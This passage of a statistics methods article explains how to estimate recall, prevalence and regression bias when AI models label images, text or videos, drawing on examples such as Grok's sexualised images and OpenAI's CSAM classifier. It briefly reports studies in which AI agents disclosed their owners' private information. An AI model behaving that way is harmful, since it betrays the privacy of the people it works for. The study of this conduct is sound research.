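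High recall is therefore plausible, but the clean sample doesn't establish it. Suppose Gemini had flagged only 50 videos, all correctly, and 3% of the remaining 3,550 had errors. A check of 100 unflagged videos would probably have given much the same result, but recall would have been only 32%.

A larger check would have taken a lot of work. The videos in the collection average 12.4 minutes, so 100 of them contain about 20 hours of footage.

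Luo and colleagues made a related mistake in their text-only study of AI agents that reveal their owners' private information. They checked 361 posts that Claude Haiku had not flagged, found disclosures in six, and reported this 1.7% as a false negative rate. It is an omission rate, because it is a share of unflagged posts. The false negative rate is the share of real disclosures that the model missed, or one minus recall.

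Haiku read 44,588 posts and flagged 9,601, leaving 34,987 unflagged. If the 361 posts are a random sample of the unflagged posts, Haiku missed about 580 disclosures. Using the precision measured at each confidence level, about 7,470 of the flagged posts were real disclosures. Recall is then about 93% (range roughly 86% to 97%). The false negative rate is about 7% instead of 1.7%.

That is still a good result, but it doesn't apply to the main analysis, which used only the posts flagged with high confidence. Those posts include about 5,470 of the roughly 8,050 real disclosures, so recall in the main analysis was about 68%.

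### What two classifiers reveal about each other

Researchers can learn something about recall from flagged items alone if they run two classifiers on the same collection. Each classifier's recall is the number of true cases it found divided by the total number of true cases. The total is unknown, but it is the same for both, so it cancels out:

recall of A / recall of B = true cases found by A / true cases found by B

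If classifier A found 1,700 flooded streets and classifier B found 1,360, B's recall is 80% of A's. This ratio is called relative recall. The actual recall of A and B could be 100% and 80%, or 10% and 8%.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison for the classifier it released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

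The doubling of precision follows from the other two figures. Suppose the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, a precision of 10%. The new classifier would flag 520 and also find about 100, a precision of 19%. Its relative recall is about 1 because it finds about as many abusive images as the old one, with about half as many images to review. But both classifiers would have a recall of about 91% if the uploads contained 110 abusive images, and about 10% if they contained 1,000.

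OpenAI's early partners reported several results, but none gives the share of all abusive uploads that the classifier catches. One company's reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision. Another company found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall for only one kind of material. A third said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

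The overlap between two classifiers' findings tells us more about missed cases than their totals do. Suppose each classifier finds 100 true cases, and 60 of these are found by both. Together they have found 140, so each has missed at least 40 and has a recall of at most about 71%. If both find the same 100, the comparison reveals no missed cases, though both may have missed many.

If the true cases that classifier B flags are a fair sample of all true cases, the share of them that classifier A also flags is an estimate of A's recall. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from the share of tagged animals in a second catch.

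OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has figures that can test this estimate. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and a grading model identified the violations by consensus over ten judgements. OpenAI then counted how many of these violations each of two safety layers caught. The prompt layer processes the user's request, and the image layer is a multimodal model that examines the image. The test covered a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it creates an image.

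| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by both | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the image layer | 87% | 77% |
| Highest recall compatible with the catches | 91% | 88% |
| Recall estimated from the overlap | 89% | 78% |

The last two rows use only the images that at least one layer caught, as a researcher would have to do if nobody had checked the rest. In standard mode the two layers caught 658 different images, so the image layer's recall could be at most 598 out of 658, or 91%. In thinking mode this upper limit was 11 percentage points above the true recall, because both layers missed 58 of the 464 violations. The estimate from the overlap was much closer to the true recall in both modes. In standard mode, the image layer caught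 469 of the 529 images that the prompt layer caught, or 89%.

The estimate works well here, probably because the two layers use different evidence. An image can be hard to judge even when the request for it was blatant. Two MLLMs that look at the same pictures are more likely to miss the same ones, such as flooded streets at night. Classifier B's true cases would then be the easy ones, and the estimate of A's recall would be too high. Two classifiers that always agree would each appear to have a recall of 100%.

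The test's prompts were deliberately difficult, so the recall figures don't describe ordinary use. The 685 and the 464 also leave out any violations the grading model missed.

### Groups whose cases go undetected

A classifier can also miss far more cases in one group than in another. OpenAI tested its CSAM classifier on labelled images as well as user uploads, and published the results by age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. At those rates, it would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in the other groups.

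Reviewers who saw only flagged images could not discover this gap. They might find flags equally precise for every group despite it, because precision depends on how many harmless images the classifier flags as well as how many abusive ones it finds. They might also notice few flagged images of Black children, but they could not tell whether the classifier had missed others or the uploads contained few such images.

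Relative recall can't measure the gap in recall between groups of children. It works for two classifiers because the true cases are the same for both, so the unknown total cancels out. Each group of children has its own unknown total, so the ratio of cases found in two groups depends on both totals as well as on recall. Measuring the gap requires labelled images from each group, including ones the classifier missed.

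The size of the gap on real platforms is uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues say that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected "if the test set is true to life", and point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, which provides free safety software, reports that OpenAI found weaker results for images of the youngest children too, and had not yet tested the classifier on video.

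Partial verification may also affect the labelled test. The images came from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, so somebody had to find and report each image first. ROOST similarly points out that statistics from such organisations reflect how much abuse people detect and report, not how much exists. If unreported images are also harder for a classifier to detect, recall on real uploads will be lower than in the test, possibly by different amounts for different groups.

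## From precision to totals, prevalence and comparisons

Researchers who label a whole collection usually want to know something about the whole collection, such as how many posts show a flood or whether one country's feed contains more harmful videos than another's. A precision estimate is only part of what they need to calculate this.

### Floors and totals

Multiplying the number of flagged items by precision estimates how many true cases they contain. In the invented flood example, that is 2,000 × 0.85 = 1,700 images, or 1.7% of the collection. Unflagged images can only add to the total, so 1,700 is a minimum estimate for the whole collection. The 95% interval for precision ran from 79% to 89%, so a cautious researcher would put the minimum at about 1,590. The flagged count of 2,000 is not a minimum, because about 300 of those images don't show a flooded street.

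Reviewing every flagged item, as Fontana and colleagues did, gives a minimum prevalence with no sampling error. At least 3.05% of their Grok conversations belonged to the category, if the reviewer judged correctly.

To estimate the total, the researcher adds the missed cases:

prevalence = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × omission rate

The sample of unflagged images gave an omission rate of 0.4%, so prevalence is 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.004, or about 2.1%. Given the range for missed cases, it could be from about 1.7% to 3.1%.

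The same total also equals flagged share × precision / recall. The raw flagged share is therefore correct when precision equals recall, because the false positives and missed cases cancel out. In the flood example, 300 false positives nearly offset 392 missed cases, so the raw 2.0% is close to the estimated 2.1%. If a better prompt removed 200 of the false positives and changed nothing else, precision would rise to 94%, but the raw share would fall to 1.8%, further from the estimated 2.1%.

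### Why precision doesn't carry over to another collection

Suppose the researcher runs the same prompt on 100,000 images from a dry season, when only 0.2% show a flooded street. If the model's recall stays at 81% and its false positive rate stays at 0.31% (300 of the 97,908 earlier images without a flooded street), it flags about 163 of the 200 images that show a flooded street and about 306 of those that don't. Precision falls from 85% to 35%.

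| Prevalence | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,250 | 245 | 99% |
| 2.1% | 1,700 | 300 | 85% |
| 0.2% | 163 | 306 | 35% |
| 0.02% | 16 | 306 | 5% |

The number of false positives hardly changes across the last three rows, because in each case nearly all the images lack a flooded street. A researcher who applied the old precision of 85% to the 469 images flagged in the dry season would estimate that 399 of them show a flooded street, more than twice the real number.

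This can also distort trends within one collection. If a team multiplies each month's flagged count by a single precision figure for the whole year, it will overestimate floods in dry months and underestimate them in wet ones.

The model's behaviour may change too. In a city full of canals, the false positive rate might be 1% instead of 0.31%. Precision would then be about 63% even if floods were as common as in the first collection. It is safest to draw a new sample of flagged items from each new collection.

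### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Recall and the false positive rate don't change merely because a category becomes rarer, so they are better candidates than precision for use in another collection. Rogan and Gladen published a correction based on them in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Every flagged item is either a true case that the model found or a false positive, so:

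flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the estimator:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study, writes the same formula in medical terms, with "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate. The correction for annotators' errors also uses the same algebra. For the dry-season images, (0.47% − 0.31%) / (81% − 0.31%) gives the correct 0.2%.

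That calculation subtracts two small and similar numbers, so a slight error in either one greatly changes the result. If the researcher had estimated the false positive rate from three false positives among 1,000 images without floods, the 95% interval would run from 0.06% to 0.87%. The estimated prevalence could then be anything from zero to 0.5%. Estimating the prevalence of a rare category this way requires many thousands of labelled negatives.

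Even for a common category, the correction can add a lot of uncertainty. The job site Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a text-only classifier that labelled 56.4% of about 4,000 records as positive. People checked about 100 records and found a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. The corrected share was 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Because this interval includes the original 56.4%, we can't conclude that the raw figure was too low, but the margin of about 1.5 points implied by 4,000 records was far too narrow.

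The denominator explains much of this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), another text-only study, points out that the estimate becomes unstable when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate. In that case, the model flags true cases and other items almost equally often, so the share it flags gives little information about prevalence.

A model that flags nothing provides no information either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a text-only test in which people confirmed 23 defects in an AI agent's conversations, but the model meant to detect them reported none. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the model's error rates.

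The estimator also assumes that the error rates are the same where the researcher measured them and where they are applied. This assumption can fail when the true cases differ. In the test by Sharshar and colleagues, for example, models caught openly harmful memes far more often than memes whose harm was implied, so recall depends on a collection's mix of the two. The assumption can also fail when the negatives differ, as with the canals.

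Researchers sometimes have to rely on the assumption without testing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a text-only study of reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from different reviewers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs of comments to measure its error rates, but none came from two human reviewers. The study applied the same error rates to such pairs and calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

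*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), also text-only, corrected the estimates for two groups separately, using 48 checked cases for each. The interval for the difference between the groups ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. Checking more cases of the same kind would narrow this interval, but it would not show that the error rates apply to the cases being compared.

A researcher who has sampled both flagged and unflagged items from the collection of interest can estimate prevalence with the simpler formula, which uses precision and the omission rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is mainly useful when the error rates have to come from outside that collection.

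### Two counts of Grok's images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 (65%) of 20,000 randomly drawn images as sexualised, and the group applied that share to all 4.6 million images to get the total.

Because the sample is random and large, sampling error is small, about 0.7 percentage points or 30,000 images either way. The classifier's errors matter more. The group reports an "F1 accuracy score of 95%". F1 combines precision and recall:

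F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). False positives (FP) and missed cases (FN) enter the formula in the same way, so the score can't be used to tell which are more common. But the difference matters for an estimated total, because false positives raise it and missed cases lower it.

| Precision | Recall | F1 | Corrected share | Corrected total |
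|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 60% | 2.8 million |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 65% | 3.0 million |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 71% | 3.3 million |

If the F1 score of 0.95 applies to the 20,000 images, neither precision nor recall can be below about 0.905, so the true share of sexualised images has to be between 59% and 72%. The conclusion that most of the images were sexualised would therefore hold, and the total would be at least 2.7 million. But F1, like precision, depends on prevalence, so a score from a test set with a different share of sexualised images could be misleading.

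The group based its figure for children on a different method, in which people checked by hand the images that an AI-assisted process had flagged. They counted 101 sexualised images of likely children, or 0.5% of the sample, which implies about 23,000 among all the images. The manual check removed false positives but could not find images the process had missed, so 23,000 is an estimated floor. Sampling error alone puts it between about 19,000 and 28,000. If the process found only half of the cases, the real total would be about 47,000.

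AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had studied similar images a few weeks earlier. Its report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), describes 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. The report names the model used to classify them, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and lists the five things it had to determine about each image: whether it showed a person, the person's apparent gender and age, whether the person was in minimal attire, and whether a public figure appeared. Other researchers could therefore ask the same model much the same questions.

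The model labeled 55% of the images that showed people as containing minimal attire. According to a footnote, "a manual examination of 100 images confirmed these fractions." If those 100 were a random sample, the human labels alone would give an estimate of the share, without the model's precision or recall. But a result of 55 out of 100 would have a 95% interval from about 45% to 64%. The two shares could also match even if the model mislabeled some images, because its errors could cancel out.

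The report gives two easily confused figures for apparent minors. The model classified about 400 images, 2% of the total, as showing someone aged 18 or under, in any clothing. Bouchaud examined these by hand and identified 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire. Like the 101 in the other study, the 30 exclude the model's false positives but may also exclude cases it missed.

Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 0.5%. Both counts could be right, because the periods overlap by only four days and "minimal attire" is narrower than "sexualised", which the Center also applied to sexual positions and situations. Bouchaud describes the collection as not exhaustive and doesn't extrapolate from it to all of Grok's images. The Center's sample was random, so it does support extrapolation.

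A third estimate shows how much the definition matters. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualised women. One model identified images of women, a second judged whether those images were sexual, and people checked a selection. An image had to pass both models, so a miss by either would exclude it. If each model had a recall of 90% and their misses were unrelated, together they would find only 81% of the true cases. The count is conservative if the missed cases outnumber the false positives.

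### Comparing periods and countries

Researchers often care more about a difference between groups than a total. If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both groups, the classifier's errors shrink the difference between the flagged shares but don't reverse the ranking. With a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.31%, the difference between the flagged shares is about 81% of the true difference.

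A very large difference can be real even if the classifier's error rates differ considerably between the groups or periods compared. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images with people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January. If the true share had stayed at 53%, the classifier's recall would have had to drop below 19% to produce that result, so classifier error is an unlikely explanation. The cause is less certain, because the safeguards had changed and so had the users, since X had meanwhile limited image generation to paying subscribers.

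The differences in the TikTok audit by Saffari and Pierri are much smaller. In their main sample, Gemini flagged 27.0% of the videos shown to accounts in France, 28.0% in Sweden and 35.5% in Italy. In their appendix, they correct such rates by multiplying them by precision and dividing by recall, both measured separately for each country on the 300 reference videos.

This factor, precision divided by recall, equals the number of harmful videos divided by the number flagged, because the shared numerator, TP, cancels. The published figures imply the counts below. The last two columns show each country's overall rate adjusted by this factor and by the Rogan-Gladen estimator, respectively.

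| Country | Flagged in reference set | Harmful in reference set | Factor | Flagged in main sample | Corrected by factor | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 of 93 | 18 of 93 | 1.50 | 27.0% | 41% | 75% |
| Italy | 35 of 98 | 47 of 98 | 1.34 | 35.5% | 48% | 47% |
| Sweden | 29 of 99 | 35 of 99 | 1.21 | 28.0% | 34% | 32% |

All three factors are above 1 because the model missed more harmful videos than it wrongly flagged. Applying the factors moves France from just below Sweden to well above it.

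Saffari and Pierri applied the factors to each age group. They report that Italy kept the highest rate for accounts with stated ages of 13, 16 and 19, but that the correction reversed the order at age 40, with about 49% for France, 38% for Italy and 33% for Sweden. Dividing these rates by the factors gives uncorrected rates of about 33%, 28% and 27%. This suggests that France already led at age 40 and that the correction widened its lead, although the paper states that Italy had the highest uncorrected rate at every age.

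The French factor is also very uncertain because it is based on only 12 missed videos and 6 false positives. If the two kinds of error were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the factor is 0.85 to 2.6, so the corrected French rate at age 40 could be anywhere from 28% to 86%. Saffari and Pierri therefore present the reversal as a reason for caution rather than as a new ranking.

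Multiplying by a fixed factor also assumes that the ratio of harmful to flagged videos is the same in the reference set and the main sample, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimator assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in both. The two corrections nearly agree for Italy and Sweden, because the model flagged about the same share of videos in both sets. In France, it flagged 13% of the reference videos but 27% of the main sample, and the two corrected rates differ by 34 percentage points.

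A French rate of 75% is hard to believe, so the error rates from the reference set probably don't apply to the main sample. The reference set was balanced by country and age, but not by whether each video came from scrolling or from a search for harmful content, so the two French sets may contain different mixtures of these videos. Labelling a random part of the main sample would have avoided this problem. Saffari and Pierri acknowledge that they don't know whether the model's measured performance carries over.

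Raw flag counts can also mislead when comparing categories, because precision differs between them. In Lambros and Wilson's text-only study of AI incidents, precision ranged from 13% to 93%. At those rates, 300 flags in the weakest category would contain about 39 true cases, while 50 flags in the strongest would contain about 47. Lambros and Wilson therefore corrected each category's count for precision and recall before ranking the risks, and included the uncertainty of both in the result. With that uncertainty included, some categories could fall anywhere within a range of ten or more places in a ranking of 20. For three categories, there was not enough data to estimate recall, so their positions in the final list come only from a survey of experts.

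### When the labels go into a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as whether a post shows a flood, varies with other characteristics. If the classifier makes more mistakes for some values of those characteristics than for others, the estimates can reflect differences in its error rate as well as real differences in the outcome.

Suppose half of the flood researcher's images come from towns with canals and half from towns without. In each group of 50,000, 1,000 images show a flooded street, and the model finds 810 of them. It also wrongly flags 294 images in the canal towns but only 10 in the others. The flagged counts are therefore 1,104 and 820, so a regression on the model's labels would show floods to be about a third more common in canal towns, when there is no difference. With this many images, the false result would be highly statistically significant. Precision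 over both groups is 84%, which does not show that the false positives are concentrated in canal towns.

Zhu and Gligorić found a real example in their clips from *Friends*. They used a regression to test whether main characters expressed more negative sentiment than supporting ones. The coefficient was +0.27 with human labels, meaning that main characters were more negative, but −0.43 with GPT-4o-mini's labels from the transcript alone. The second result was also statistically significant, and the transcript alone had given the most accurate labels of all the inputs they tried. They attribute the reversal to the main characters' more emotionally varied dialogue, which made the model's errors depend on a character's role.

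Even a highly accurate classifier can bias an analysis that treats its labels as correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of a text-only classifier that was right 90% of the time. When its labels were used in a regression as if they were correct, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that small errors also cause substantial bias with images, including when measuring perceived violence in protest photographs.

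One response is to simulate the model's errors. The researcher changes labels at random, at the model's known error rates, reruns the regression many times and checks whether the result holds. In a text-only study, Luo and colleagues found that AI agents that resembled their owners more closely were more likely to disclose private information about them, by 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance. They report that this association held up in simulations of classification noise. Such a test is reliable only to the extent that the simulated errors resemble the real ones. If the flood researcher spread the 304 false positives evenly over both kinds of town, the simulation would miss the effect of their uneven distribution.

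### Combining model labels with human ones

A more direct response is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the result. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they exist isn't enough. In the flood example, relabeling the 200 reviewed images would remove 30 false positives but leave about 270 others in the data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a text-only study, notes that such replacement can leave bias from the model's remaining errors.

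Prediction-powered inference works like Kim's design for saving human reviews. It subtracts the model's average error on the labelled items from the model's result for the whole collection. Suppose people label 1,000 images drawn at random from all 100,000, and find four flooded streets that the model missed and three false positives. The model undercounts by one image per 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so the estimate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%. The margin of error is about 0.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the human labels alone. The same principle works for regression coefficients.

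Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, gives each item an adjusted label:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of review

The second term applies only to items that people reviewed. The full method predicts human labels from the model's label and other information, but the simplest version uses the model's label as the prediction, with 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged. In the flood example, each flagged image had a 10% chance of review, so one that reviewers rejected represents itself and nine other false positives that nobody reviewed. Its adjusted label is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. A flood that reviewers found among the unflagged images gets 196, because they reviewed one in 196 of those images. The adjusted labels add up to 2,092, the same total as before, and the researcher can use them as the outcome in a regression.

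These methods remove bias but can leave wide intervals. Zhu and Gligorić tested prediction-powered inference with 100 human labels for each task. On TikTok, the model had assigned the hashtag "funnyvideos" to 10.7% of videos, while creators had used it on 5.0%. The correction lowered the estimate to 7.0%, with an interval from 3.1% to 11.0%. The intervals for all 18 hashtags contained the true share, although some estimates moved further from it. For the *Friends* regression, the corrected coefficient was +0.19, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.5. This interval includes zero, so the correction removed the false finding but could not establish the true one.

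More human labels make the corrected estimates more reliable. When Zhu and Gligorić repeated the correction with many different samples, the 95% intervals for the hashtag "travel" contained the true share 80% of the time with 80 labels and 97% of the time with 200. They found that about 100 labels were enough for stable estimates of shares, and they recommend at least 200 for regressions. Rarer categories may need more, since a random sample of 200 flood images would contain only about four flooded streets.

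It is less clear which method is better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on text-only tasks. Design-based supervised learning often removed more bias and used the labels more efficiently, but its performance varied more between datasets. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that such corrections can be more efficient when researchers keep the model's probability for every possible label instead of only the most likely label.

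A sample of only flagged items doesn't meet the requirements of either method. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that prediction-powered inference works because the labelled sample and the full set represent the same population. In a sample of flagged images, the model's label is always yes and people confirm 85%, so the average error appears to be 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the flagged share of 2% gives a prevalence of −13%.

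Design-based supervised learning requires every item to have a known, non-zero probability of review. When people review only flagged items, that probability is zero for the other 98,000 images, so the formula would divide by zero. Also reviewing a random sample of unflagged images meets the requirement, but the sample may still be too small for the comparison. The two missed floods in the flood example are too few to tell whether the model misses more floods in towns with canals.
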